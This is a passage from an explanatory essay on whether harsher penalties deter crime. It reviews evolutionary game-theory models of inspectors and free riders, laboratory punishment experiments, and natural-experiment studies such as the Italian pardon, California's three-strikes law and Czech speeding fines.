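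One simulation started with 1,000 citizens, half of them stealing, and 100 inspectors, half of them checking. Each of the 100,000 runs per setting continued until all the citizens were behaving the same way and so were all the inspectors. Theft nearly always died out when the penalty was very heavy. It also died out when the penalty was only slightly greater than the gain from stealing. At intermediate penalties, there was a high risk that all the citizens would end up stealing.

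Very heavy and very light penalties end theft in different ways. With a very heavy penalty, the loop passes so close to zero theft that a small chance fluctuation can end it. With a very light penalty, inspectors have to check nearly everyone to make theft unprofitable, so the loop passes close to the point where all inspectors are checking. Once they all are, theft dies out slowly, because a thief loses very little on average. This is expensive because every inspector keeps checking forever.

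The result for heavy penalties depends on the questionable assumption that inspectors and citizens share the same Δ, which grows with the penalty. An inspector who sees that a colleague saved 2 by staying at home copies him with probability 2/Δ. That probability falls from 20% at a severity of 20, where Δ is 10, to 0.2% at a severity of 1,010, where Δ is 1,000. It isn't clear why a harsher penalty for thieves should make inspectors a hundred times slower to learn from each other, but in this model theft dies out partly because it does. If each group had a Δ based on its own payoffs, raising the severity from 20 to 100 would make theft swing only between about 11% and 31%, much further from extinction.

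When inspectors are very rare, severity again makes no difference. Such a small group soon settles on either checking or not checking, depending on whether theft starts above or below k/r, which is 20% in the example. If 30% of people steal at first, checking is worthwhile, so all the inspectors do it and theft disappears. If only 10% steal at first, the inspectors all stop checking and theft spreads to everyone.

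That is a poor basis for planning a police force, because it requires that no inspector ever tries checking again. In a town full of thieves, one inspector who started checking would do very well, and others would soon copy them. Quinteros, Villena and Ben Makhlouf (2022) also apply the replicator equation to citizens and inspectors in *On the Dynamics and Stability of the Crime and Punishment Game*. They find that an honest population is never stable by itself, but that a high enough penalty can lead to a population in which people are honest and monitoring continues.

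### Monitoring that learns from data

Inspectors may also check buildings to find out where the problems are. In New York, analysts combined city databases to predict which buildings contained illegal and dangerous conversions. The share of followed-up cases in which inspectors found conditions bad enough to order people out then rose from 13% to more than 70%. But if a city stops inspecting a building because it looks safe, it will no longer find out whether the building is still safe.

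*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an agency with this problem. The risk of infractions switches unannounced between high and low, and people can offend only while it is high. The agency discovers an infraction only if it is monitoring at the time. People offend if they expect monitoring to be below g/s.

If an agency ignores its data, the inspection game applies again. Suppose that risk is high half the time, that opportunities arise at a rate of four a month while it is high, that full monitoring costs the agency 1.5 a month, and that each undetected infraction costs it 1. People then take 75% of their opportunities, and raising the penalty doesn't change that share as long as the penalty exceeds the gain from an infraction.

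If the agency values what it might learn from monitoring, it monitors more than the current risk alone would justify. Potential offenders know this and offend less. In this case, a harsher penalty reduces infractions further. With the harsher penalty, less monitoring is needed to deter people, but an agency that wants to learn will reduce its monitoring to that level only if there are fewer infractions to find.

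An agency that uses its data but places no value on gathering more will check a place only when its current beliefs justify the cost. In the long run, it does no better than an agency that ignores its data, because it stops checking, and so stops learning, just when a place begins to look safe. Che and colleagues say that harsher penalties have no effect on infractions in this case either. This seems to be a mistake, because their own condition for the infraction rate depends on the level of monitoring that deters people, which in turn depends on the penalty.

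The advantage of learning also depends on secrecy. If potential offenders can see the agency's data, they offend more when the agency thinks the risk is low and less when it thinks the risk is high. They can adjust so exactly that the agency gains nothing from extra checks, and its losses are the same as if it had never collected any data.

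## What do harsher fines do to cooperation in groups?

Unlike a bicycle thief, who takes from one owner, someone who dodges a tax takes a little from everybody and hopes that everybody else will go on paying. Game theorists use the public goods game to study this temptation. In one version, five neighbours can each put 1 into a common fund. A sponsor triples the fund and divides it equally among all five, including anyone who put in nothing. Each contribution returns only 0.6 to the person who made it, so each neighbour is always 0.4 better off keeping his money. But if all five contribute, each ends up 2 ahead, whereas if nobody does, nobody gains anything.

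The table shows one neighbour's payoff, assuming that free riders always pay the fine.

| Others who contribute | He contributes | He free rides, no fine | Fine of 0.3 | Fine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The gain from free riding, g, is 0.4 in every row, so a fine of 0.3 changes nothing and a fine of 0.5 makes contributing the better choice. For people who calculate, the saturation point is 0.4.

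So far this is the same as the offending condition. But in a group, somebody also has to impose the fines, and doing so reduces their own payoff. A neighbour who contributes but leaves the punishing to others therefore does better than one who does both. Researchers call this neighbour a second-order free rider, and the problem he creates recurs below.

### The Fermi rule

In most of these models, players copy each other instead of calculating. A common assumption is the Fermi rule, which borrows its formula from physics. If a player has a payoff of A and compares himself with someone who has B, he copies that person with probability

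1/(1 + e^(−(B − A)/K))

K stands for noise, such as mistakes and bad information. When K is 0.1, a player copies someone who is 0.1 ahead of him 73% of the time, someone 0.3 ahead 95% of the time, and someone 0.5 ahead 99% of the time. He also copies someone 0.1 behind him 27% of the time. When K is 0.5, he copies someone 0.5 ahead only 73% of the time.

Suppose the neighbours belong to a large population that keeps forming new groups at random, and that players compare average payoffs. Without a fine, contributors earn 0.4 less than free riders. With fines of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they earn 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 more, and the chance that a free rider copies a contributor is 73%, 95% and 99% respectively. Raising the fine to 9 would add less than one percentage point.

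As in the earlier copying model, this levelling off affects speed more than the final outcome. In a large, well-mixed population, any fine above 0.4 eventually leads everyone to cooperate. If cooperation stays below 100% however harsh the fine is, something other than the levelling off must be the cause.

### Free riders whom nobody can fine

In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, Flores and Han (2024) simulated a game in which players could promise to contribute. The 10,000 players sat on a square grid and played in overlapping groups of five, with K at 0.1. Each player had one of eight fixed strategies, which determined whether to sign up to a joint commitment, whether to contribute if enough players signed, and whether to contribute if too few did. An outside authority fined only players who had signed a commitment that took effect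 and then kept their money.

Harsher fines increased cooperation at first, provided that the commitment needed at least two signatures. But however many signatures it needed, raising the fine eventually stopped making a difference, because free riders can avoid the fine by never signing. Once the fine is harsh enough to drive out the people who sign and cheat, the only free riders left are those who never signed, and a higher fine doesn't affect them.

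The plateau came sooner when the commitment needed fewer signatures. If two signatures out of five are enough, the other three members can refuse to sign and still take their share of what the signers put in. If all five must sign, one refusal cancels the arrangement, and members who contribute only under a commitment keep their money. A free rider then has to sign to exploit them, which exposes him to the fine. So Flores and Han found the most cooperation when the commitment needed many signatures and punishment was strong. Large enough rewards for keeping a commitment worked whatever the number required, because they gave people a reason to sign.

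Criminal law isn't much like this model, since it applies to people whether or not they have agreed to it. The model is closer to a treaty that some countries never join, or a tax that people escape by not registering. In such cases, a modest penalty for not registering may increase cooperation more than a harsh penalty for filing a false return.

A fine is also useless if nobody can impose it. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, modelled a community whose members pay for the punishing institution in advance. Suppose contributing to the public good costs 1, and the institution needs the support of at least 20% of a large community to operate. Supporting it costs each backer 4 until support reaches that level, after which the backers share the bill. If everyone else neither contributes nor supports the institution, a fine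 of 3 lets the backers take over only if they start as more than 40% of the community. A fine of 5 lowers the required share to 20%. A fine of 50 leaves it at 20%, because below that level nobody collects any fines. For the same reason, a community in which nobody pays for the institution stays that way however severe the fine is.

### When a harsher fine undoes the gain

In a well-mixed population, people who punish others at their own expense tend to disappear, because second-order free riders get the same benefits without that expense. Punishers can do better when everyone interacts only with neighbours. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) put players on a grid in groups of five and multiplied their contributions by 3.8.

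In one version, the punishers also contributed. Punishers and non-punishing contributors formed separate clusters that each competed with the free riders, and the punishers did better. When the cost of punishing was 0.1, free riders died out once the fine passed about 0.33, and harsher fines had no further benefit.

In the other version, the punishers were themselves free riders. These hypocrites fined everyone else who didn't contribute, including each other. A moderate fine still increased cooperation, because the hypocrites lived off the contributors but also kept ordinary free riders away from them. Harsher fines hurt the hypocrites as well, leaving fewer of them to punish others. When punishing cost only 0.01, ordinary free riders came back once the fine exceeded about 2.2. At about 3.9 the last hypocrites disappeared, and from then on the population behaved exactly as if there were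 no fine.

This reversal happens only when free riders are the only ones who punish and have to pay the fines themselves. With these contributions, punishing must also cost less than about 0.095. Perhaps the nearest real case is a corrupt police force whose officers arrest one another. The reversal is a poor argument against harsh penalties in general, but it shows how a penalty can backfire by removing the people who enforce it.

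### Ordinary people and recurring crime

In the two-player inspection game, crime could rise and fall because inspectors and thieves responded to each other. *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (Perc, Donnay and Helbing, 2013) adds ordinary people, who neither commit crimes nor inspect. Criminals gain from ordinary people and are fined when they meet an inspector. Inspecting always lowers an inspector's payoff, but inspectors earn a reward for each criminal next to them.

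When criminals, inspectors and ordinary people live on a grid and copy their neighbours by the Fermi rule, the three groups can replace one another in a cycle. Criminals spread through areas of ordinary people, because there is plenty to steal. Inspectors then spread through the criminals. Once crime is rare, inspecting is a waste of money, so ordinary people replace the inspectors, and criminals can then spread again.

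A harsher fine doesn't necessarily end recurring crime. When a crime gains a fifth of the fine and an inspector earns half of the fine per criminal, the outcome depends on the cost of inspecting. If it is more than about 61% of the fine, everyone ends up a criminal. Between 56% and 61%, everyone ends up an inspector, so there is no crime but everyone still pays for inspection. Below 56%, all three groups survive and crime keeps coming back. Raising the fine lowers the cost of inspection relative to the fine, so it can move a society from no crime to recurring crime. Perc and colleagues conclude that general claims such as "increasing the fine reduces criminal activity" tend to be wrong.

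In *A double-edged sword* (2015), Perc and Szolnoki found that once the reward for inspectors was high enough, raising it further increased the number of ordinary people, who never receive it, much as feeding rabbits can lead to more foxes. They also tried three grades of inspector, who spent different amounts on punishing and imposed fines to match. Compared with uniform punishment, this reduced crime only when the temptation to commit it was low, and it increased crime over a wide range of conditions.

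Perc and colleagues cite American robberies as evidence that crime is recurrent. The robbery rate rose from the 1960s, stayed around 200 per 100,000 people for twenty years and fell in the 1990s. This is weak support for the model, because they didn't fit it to these figures and a long plateau followed by a lasting fall doesn't look much like a cycle. They also mention unemployment, demography and policing, any of which might explain the same pattern.

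### Mild and severe fines in the laboratory

In *If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) had Chinese undergraduates play a related game in groups of five. In the game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each wants the other to clear it but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. If both players in a pair shovelled, each got 1, and if neither did, both got 0. When shovelling was a light burden, someone who did it alone got 0.8 and the shirker got 1.2. When it was a heavy burden, the payoffs were 0.2 and 1.8. Anyone who had shovelled could then pay 1 to fine every shirker in the group, by 2 in some sessions and by 4 in others.

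In the cheap version, the severe fine produced no clear increase in cooperation. The 95% confidence interval for the cooperation rate was 71% to 85% with the mild fine and 65% to 89% with the severe one. Average payoffs were between 3.41 and 3.56 with the mild fine and between 3.09 and 3.40 with the severe one. The intervals for cooperation are too wide to rule out a modest difference, but the drop in payoffs is fairly clear.

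In the costly version, groups most often had one cooperator without punishment, two with the mild fine and three with the severe fine. The mild fine left people poorer on average than no punishment, while the severe fine left them better off.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that large fines may have a paralysing psychological effect. A simpler explanation is that a fine's effect depends on whether it exceeds the gain from shirking. If payoffs add up across the four other members, as the reported averages suggest, someone who shirks while the other four shovel gains 0.8 in the low-cost version and 3.2 in the high-cost one. A fine of 2 already exceeds the first gain, but only the fine of 4 exceeds the second.

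### Higher contributions and lower welfare

A group can cooperate more and still be worse off, because punishment costs both the punisher and the person punished. Experimenters had argued for two decades about whether the gains from cooperation outweigh these costs, usually changing one feature of the game at a time. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied fourteen features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, whether players could chat, and how much a punishment cost the punisher and took from the person punished. They ran 360 conditions with 7,100 people. The conditions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could pay to punish each other.

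The first 320 conditions ran once each to look for patterns, and the other 40 ran eight to twelve times each to test those patterns. Welfare is on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything, without any punishment or reward.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
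| Welfare, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Welfare, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Without punishment, welfare roughly matched contributions. If punishing had cost nothing, contributions of 80% should have produced welfare of about 0.80, so punishment in the first wave used up about a sixth of the value of full cooperation. The drop in the second wave was smaller, and chance could explain it, though only barely.

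The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, punishment cut welfare from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Statistical tests indicated that chance didn't explain all of the variation, although the best and worst of twenty noisy estimates will look more extreme than the true effects.

The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether players could communicate. Scrambling that information made the statistical model's errors 60% larger. Scrambling the next most important feature, whether players had to opt into or out of contributing, made them 18% larger. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could communicate. None of the 553 people who tried to forecast the results, 53 of them academics, did better than the model.

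The amount a punishment cost the punisher and the amount it took from the punished player predicted almost nothing. But the experiment didn't test whether severity matters, because players decided for themselves how much to punish. When each coin they spent took more from the punished player, they could spend fewer coins. Alsobay and colleagues add that their model may have missed the effect.

Theoretical models also distinguish the fine that is best for cooperation from the one that is best for welfare. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024), Han, Duong and Perc analysed an institution that spends 1 unit for every 3 it takes from a free rider. Each act of cooperation adds 1 to total welfare, while a fine of 1.6 removes about 2.1 once the institution's cost is included. Welfare was highest at about that fine, with roughly 80% of people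 cooperating. Harsher fines produced more cooperation, but the benefit was smaller than the added cost of punishment. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues proved that the best incentive for welfare is either zero or close to one particular target. According to *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), punishment is better for cooperation and reward is better for welfare when people punish and reward each other directly.

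In all of these totals, an offender's loss counts as much as anyone else's, as someone who denies basic desert would want. But the totals also include the fine as money destroyed, whereas Becker counted it as a transfer. The welfare results therefore fit prison better than they fit actual fines.

### From games to criminal law

Models like these can disprove the general claim that harsher penalties must reduce offending as long as people respond to incentives, because the hypocrites on their grid are a counterexample. The models can also help identify what to check before raising a penalty, such as whether some offenders can escape it and who will have to enforce it. They can't show whether the penalty for burglary is already on a plateau, because that depends on quantities such as K that nobody has measured for burglars.

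Crime also differs from free riding. D'Orsogna and Perc (2014), in *Statistical physics of crime*, point out that criminals may actively seek to harm others, whereas a free rider only fails to help, and that fighting crime can involve dangers that paying into a fund does not. In many of the games the victims do the punishing, and they may do it out of anger or in revenge for an earlier fine. The finding that punishment often lowers welfare may be partly due to such feuds, which criminal courts are supposed to prevent.

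In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, who helped lead the 360-condition experiment, warned of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings." He advised policymakers to run a similar experiment in the setting they care about. That might be feasible for parking fines, but a legislature would probably not assign prison terms at random.

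## What do studies of real penalties show about severity?

A pardon, a birthday or a legal limit sometimes leaves very similar people facing different penalties. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they can compare the two groups without having arranged the difference themselves. Some researchers who made such comparisons found that longer sentences deter a good deal, while others found almost no effect.

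People cite these studies for three claims that are easy to confuse: that harsher penalties don't deter more crime, that the added deterrence shrinks as penalties become severe, and that it is too small to justify the added punishment. A thirty-year sentence might deter slightly more people than a twenty-year one, but far too few to justify the extra ten years. The third claim would then be true even though the first was false.

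### Why the effect is hard to measure

In the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers compared crime in places with long and short sentences. They measured the certainty of punishment by the number of prison admissions per reported crime, and severity by the median time served. They consistently found less crime where punishment was more certain, but no steady pattern between severity and crime.

Durlauf and Nagin trust neither result, because crime also affects punishment. If states with a lot of burglary respond with longer sentences, those states may still have more burglary than others, even though the sentences deter some burglars.

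The link between more certain punishment and less crime could come from bad record-keeping. Suppose that every year a city has 1,000 burglaries and sends 20 burglars to prison. If the police record all 1,000 burglaries one year but only 800 the next, the share of burglaries punished with prison will appear to rise from 2% to 2.5%, and burglary will appear to fall by a fifth.

Long sentences can reduce crime by keeping offenders in prison as well as by deterring people. If burglary falls after a state doubles the sentence for it, burglars may be frightened or they may be in prison. In the 1990s researchers turned to comparing crime rates with the number of people in prison, which made this problem worse. Their estimates ranged from no effect to a 0.4% fall in crime for every 1% rise in prisoners, but nobody can tell how much of the fall was deterrence. Durlauf and Nagin add that a legislature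 can't directly choose the number of prisoners, which depends on how many people offend, who goes to prison, and for how long.

Incapacitation can prevent many crimes. After Italy released more than a third of its prisoners in 2006, Buonanno and Raphael used the change in national crime rates to estimate that a year in prison prevents 14 to 18 crimes, mostly thefts and robberies. To isolate deterrence, researchers need to compare people who are all free to offend but face different penalties if they do, and the Italian release created such a group too.

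### The Italian pardon

In July 2006 the Italian Parliament passed a pardon to relieve severe prison overcrowding. It took three years off the sentence of nearly every prisoner whose crime dated from before May of that year, with exceptions for offences such as terrorism and mafia crimes. The prison population fell abruptly from 60,710 to 38,847. But anyone who committed another crime within five years, and received more than two years for it, would also have to serve the time that the pardon had taken off their earlier sentence.

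Drago, Galbiati and Vertova realised in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (2009) that this threatened similar people with different penalties. Suppose two men have the same sentence, but one entered prison a year before the other. If they are released on the same day, the first has one year left unserved and the second has two. If both then consider a robbery that carries ten years, the first faces eleven years and the second twelve, only because they entered prison at different times.

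Of the 20,950 people in the study, 11.5% returned to prison on a new charge within seven months. Each extra month of threatened prison time reduced that chance by 0.16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.05 points. Drago and colleagues convert this into an elasticity, the percentage change in offending for each 1% increase in severity. Their figure is −0.74, so a 10% longer sentence would reduce reoffending by about 7%. Over a full year, they expect an elasticity nearer −0.45.

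The conversion relies on Drago and colleagues' assumption that time served made no difference to reoffending. Someone threatened with an extra month had also served a month less. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reviewed about three dozen studies and concluded that prison tends to make people more likely to offend after release. If that is right, part of the Italian effect came from serving less time, and the threat achieved less than it seems. Drago and colleagues cite a study from Georgia in which longer stays reduced reoffending, which would mean the threat achieved more than it seems.

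These people had also just left prison and presumably knew roughly how much time was left on their sentences. The researchers doubt that the result applies to people who have never been in prison.

### Three strikes in California

California's three-strikes law of 1994 threatened a much larger increase. Someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for any third felony. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a less serious offense. The groups were alike in age, race and time spent in prison. Nagin reports in *Deterrence* that arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group with two strikes.

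Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, compare this with how much the law raised the expected sentence. It rose from about 60 months to at least 260, an increase of more than 300%, which gives an elasticity of about −0.07. This can't fairly be compared with −0.74, because even if the law had ended crime altogether in this group, the same calculation would have given only −0.3. Averaging over such a large increase can also hide a stronger response to the first part of it. For the robber who discounted the future at 0.2 a year, the extra 200 months would add only 56% to the weight of the sentence.

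Radha Iyengar studied the same law and found that crime fell 16% among people facing a second strike, which doubled the sentence, and 29% among those facing a third. The doubling seems to have reduced crime more per added year than the third-strike sentence did, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. According to Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, Iyengar also found that the law led some offenders to commit more serious crimes, which is a failure of what Stigler called marginal deterrence.

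### Turning eighteen in Florida

In Florida, a burglary committed the day before a person turns 18 normally goes to juvenile court, and one committed a day later goes to adult court. Lee and McCrary followed 64,073 young people who had been arrested at least once before age 17 to see whether their arrests dropped suddenly at 18. Young people change in many ways around that age, but few of those changes happen on the birthday itself.

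The probability that an arrest led to an adult sentence of prison or jail rose from about 3% to 17%, and Lee and McCrary estimate that the expected sentence rose by about 230%. Offending fell by about 2%, which could easily be due to chance, but they could rule out a fall of 11% or more.

Lee and McCrary considered whether the police might have been letting off 17-year-olds, which would have hidden a real fall in crime at 18. To reduce that risk, they counted only serious offences, such as robbery and burglary, that an officer would be unlikely to overlook. They also found that people arrested just after turning 18 were less likely to be arrested again within 30 days than those arrested just before, because more of them were locked up. A researcher with only yearly figures could have mistaken this effect of locking people up for deterrence. An earlier study using yearly figures put the elasticity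 for violent juvenile crime at about −0.4, whereas Lee and McCrary's model of offending implies one no stronger than −0.13.

Some of these teenagers may not have realized how much had changed. In a national survey that Nagin describes, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by only about five percentage points when they reached adulthood. The crimes they admitted to didn't change convincingly either.

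### Drunk drivers and speeding fines

Road offences are easier to study because a machine measures them. In Washington State, a driver over the legal drinking age commits an offence at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 and a more serious one above 0.15. Drivers can't control their blood alcohol precisely enough to stay just under a limit, so those just below each limit should closely resemble those just above it. Hansen compared how many drivers in each group the police tested again for drunk driving, or tried to test, over the next four years.

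A first conviction at the lower limit brings at least a day in jail, a fine of at least $865.50 and a 90-day licence suspension. At the higher limit, the minimums are two days in jail and a $1,120.50 fine, and the suspension lasts a year. Crossing the lower limit reduced repeat drunk driving by about 2 percentage points, or 17%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Crossing the higher limit reduced it by a further point, or 9%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

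The result at 0.15 is more useful for judging severity because drivers on both sides of that limit are punished. They also face the same penalties if convicted again, so the difference in reoffending must come from what they went through this time. This is special deterrence through experience, unless the longer suspension kept some drivers off the road or the process led them to seek help. Hansen thinks deterrence is the main explanation but can't entirely rule out the others.

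The results for speeding fines were different. In Říčany, a commuter town outside Prague, cameras recorded every trip past them by more than a million cars, whether or not the driver was speeding. Drivers got a ticket if they were at least 14 km/h over the limit, and the fine rose from about $40 to $85 above a second cutoff. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2022) found that a ticket cut the share of trips above the limit by a third. In the 2020 version of the paper, they reported that this share fell from 30% to 20% and that drivers' chance of another ticket fell by 70%. The effect hadn't faded two years later.

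On average, the higher fine had no statistically significant extra effect, but it did have one on trips when conditions favoured speeding, which is when the fastest driving happens. Traxler's claim that the amount of the fine "is not important", quoted in Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, is therefore slightly too strong.

Getting a ticket didn't raise the fine for the next one, so a driver who already understood the system had no reason to change. Dušek and Traxler think that drivers learned from the ticket that somebody was enforcing the limit. They didn't learn the exact speed that triggers a ticket, though, and slowed down to just below the speed limit when they could have gone almost 14 km/h faster without getting one. A driver who has learned that speeding leads to fines may not learn much more from a bigger fine.

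This is weak evidence about what would happen if the town doubled its fines for everyone and publicized the change, because drivers on both sides of the second cutoff faced the same future fines. The study compares only what they had already paid. Higher fines also make payment slightly less certain. In *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues*, Traxler and Dušek (2025) estimated that raising a fine by 10% reduces the share of drivers who pay on time by 1.2 percentage points, though revenue still rises by about 9%.

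### Nagin's conclusion about certainty

Beccaria preferred certain punishments to severe ones. Nagin has refined this view, claiming that crime is deterred by the certainty of apprehension, meaning the chance that the police catch the offender, rather than by the severity of the punishment.

The refinement explains the Florida result better. When people turned 18, their chance of arrest stayed the same, but those arrested became more likely to go to prison and faced longer sentences. Offending barely changed, though it should have dropped clearly if certainty of punishment were what mattered.

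One reason why arrest might matter so much is that it has costs of its own. Someone may lose a job or the respect of his family as soon as the police take him away, however short the sentence turns out to be. Let a be the chance of arrest, f the cost of the arrest itself, c the chance that an arrest leads to prison, and L the cost of the prison term. The expected penalty is then

a(f + cL)

If f is 50, c is 0.2 and L is 100, the part in brackets is 70. Doubling the prison term raises it to 90, so the expected penalty rises by 29%. Doubling the chance of arrest raises the expected penalty by 100%. Becker inferred that offenders must like risk because certainty has a greater effect than severity. But this calculation gives the same pattern for people who are indifferent to risk.

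Nagin recommends, as he did in earlier work with Durlauf, moving money from prisons to police, and especially putting officers where they are visible in high-crime areas. An officer standing outside a shop can prevent a theft without arresting anyone. Durlauf and Nagin say that studies consistently find less crime where there is a greater police presence, and some of the better studies rely on sudden changes, such as extra patrols during a terror alert. But more police may also mean more arrests, so some of the reduction could be due to incapacitation.

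In a clearer test, researchers in New Jersey randomly assigned 198 people on probation to different groups. All of them owed money to the courts and could afford to pay. Of those under normal supervision, 13% paid in full, compared with 39% of those who received a formal notice threatening them with jail. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that the name implies that jail mattered as well as certainty. A penalty that is certain has to be unpleasant enough for people to care about, but it needn't be severe.

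### When swift and certain punishment disappoints

The most famous test of certainty in punishment began in Hawaii, where Judge Steven Alm was tired of probationers failing repeated drug tests without consequence. Under his programme, HOPE, each violation promptly led to a short jail stay. HOPE resembles focused deterrence, in which the authorities tell a small group of likely offenders exactly what will happen if they reoffend.

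Researchers randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. After a year, 21% of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. The HOPE group had also spent about half as many days in jail or prison, although HOPE was much quicker to send them there. This result is close to ideal for anyone who thinks nobody deserves to suffer, because there was less crime and less punishment.

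Similar programmes elsewhere did not repeat HOPE's success. When counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas tried them with about 1,500 people, arrests fell only from 44% to 40%, and new convictions didn't fall at all. A trial in Delaware found almost no difference. Roodman could find no agreement about why. Alm said that HOPE had always helped people to change as well as sanctioning them, but the Texas programme had also provided drug treatment to about a third of its participants. Roodman suspects that deterrence of any kind is weak among people with few other options.

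Even where the certainty of punishment deters people, the effect may not last. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood, and publicized the law heavily. Deaths and serious injuries on the roads dropped noticeably, but Roodman calls this the classic case of deterrence that wore off. The drivers in Říčany didn't return to their old habits, perhaps because the cameras were always there.

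Swiftness has less support than certainty. In another study of speeding tickets, Dušek and Traxler found no robust difference in later speeding between drivers who got their tickets quickly and those who waited longer, although the experts they surveyed had expected one.

### Has research tested severity properly?

Nagin bases his view of imprisonment on five studies he finds convincing: the New Jersey experiment, Helland and Tabarrok on three strikes, Lee and McCrary on Florida, the survey of young men, and a study of Richmond, Virginia, where the threat of longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. The five don't include research on the Italian pardon, which produced the strongest evidence that longer sentences deter. Including it would not overturn his conclusion about certainty, but it would make severity look more effective.

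Mears and Stafford argue more broadly in *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) that classical deterrence theory covers the costs and rewards of both committing crime and obeying the law. Many studies measure only the penalty. Mears and Stafford say these studies are important but neither test nor alter the classical theory.

Under the offending condition, the effect of raising the penalty s depends on the probability of punishment q and on how many people have gains close to the expected penalty qs. Adding 100 to the penalty raises the expected penalty by 2 if courts punish one offence in fifty, but by 50 if they punish one in two. A study that found no effect in the first setting would therefore tell us very little about the second. This is a good reason not to generalise from a null result, but a weaker reason to think that long sentences work, since most real burglaries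 are probably closer to the first setting.

Researchers may also look for an effect over too short a time. *Dynamics of Deterrence* describes a "lost cohort" of Americans born in the mid-to-late 1960s, who had higher rates of arrest and imprisonment throughout their lives than the generations before and after them. It suggests that tough policies may deter people who grow up later, after seeing what happened to their elders. If so, a study that follows people for seven months or four years would miss this effect. But generations differ in many ways besides the prison sentences they grew up with.

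Natural experiments can also overstate the effect of a harsher law. The Italians who risked one year in prison and those who risked two lived under the same police, who had little reason to treat them differently. If a country lengthened everybody's sentences, the police might relax, as inspectors did to some extent in Rauhut's laboratory. The law could then have a smaller effect than the comparison between individuals suggests.

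### No effect, a shrinking effect, or a poor bargain?

Severity does sometimes have an effect, as the results from Italy, California and Washington State show. It may have almost none on Florida teenagers and most drivers in Říčany, although failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. In Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Do harsher punishments make society safer?*, the criminologist Malouke Kuiper says that years of research have turned up "no evidence that harsher punishments are effective in reducing crime". A review article she co-wrote, *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025), is more cautious. It lists thirteen ways punishment might affect offending, five that reduce it and eight that encourage it, and finds the evidence on many of them mixed and inconclusive. If several of these operate at once, a harsher sentence could deter some people, make others more likely to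 offend, and leave the crime rate about the same.

The claim that the effect shrinks as sentences get longer is plausible but has mostly indirect support. Nagin concludes from the studies that short jail terms have a real effect and that extra years on long sentences have little or none. But he is comparing people who owed money in New Jersey with repeat felons in California, so the difference might be due to the people studied. The Italian study allows a comparison within one country. Each extra month reduced reoffending by 0.23 percentage points among people with original sentences of up to 18 months and by 0.13 points among those with sentences above 50 months, but that difference could be due to chance. Among people with original sentences above 69 months, the effect was only 0.06 points and not clearly different from zero. Perhaps a month matters less to someone who already expects a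 long sentence. Drago and colleagues think instead that the more dangerous prisoners can't be deterred, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The claim about cost has the strongest support. The table uses elasticities from the Italian and American studies to estimate the effect of making sentences 10% longer while the certainty of punishment stays the same.

| Elasticity | Change in crime | Change in total prison time |
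|---|---|---|
| −0.74 (Italy, seven months) | −7.4% | +1.9% |
| −0.45 (Italy, one year) | −4.5% | +5.1% |
| −0.13 (Florida, strongest estimate) | −1.3% | +8.6% |
| −0.07 (California) | −0.7% | +9.2% |

In the earlier example where gains ran evenly from 0 to 100, a harsher threat could reduce total punishment. That would require an elasticity below −1 here, and none of these is that strong. With the Italian figure for seven months, crime would fall appreciably and imprisonment would rise slightly. With the Californian figure, nearly all of the extra severity would fall on people it had failed to deter.

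The three-strikes law itself was less worthwhile than the last row suggests. If it prevented a fifth of crimes and made sentences more than four times as long, it would eventually require about three and a half times as much imprisonment for this group. Nagin reports that Helland and Tabarrok's own analysis found that the cost probably far exceeded the benefit. Durlauf and Nagin think there are credible arguments that American sentences in general cost more than they are worth. Roodman agrees, and estimates that at current American levels of imprisonment, the crimes prison causes after people are released roughly offset those it prevents by holding them. He acknowledges that this is uncertain. He could get the data for only eight of the studies he reviewed, and his reanalysis found serious problems in seven of them.

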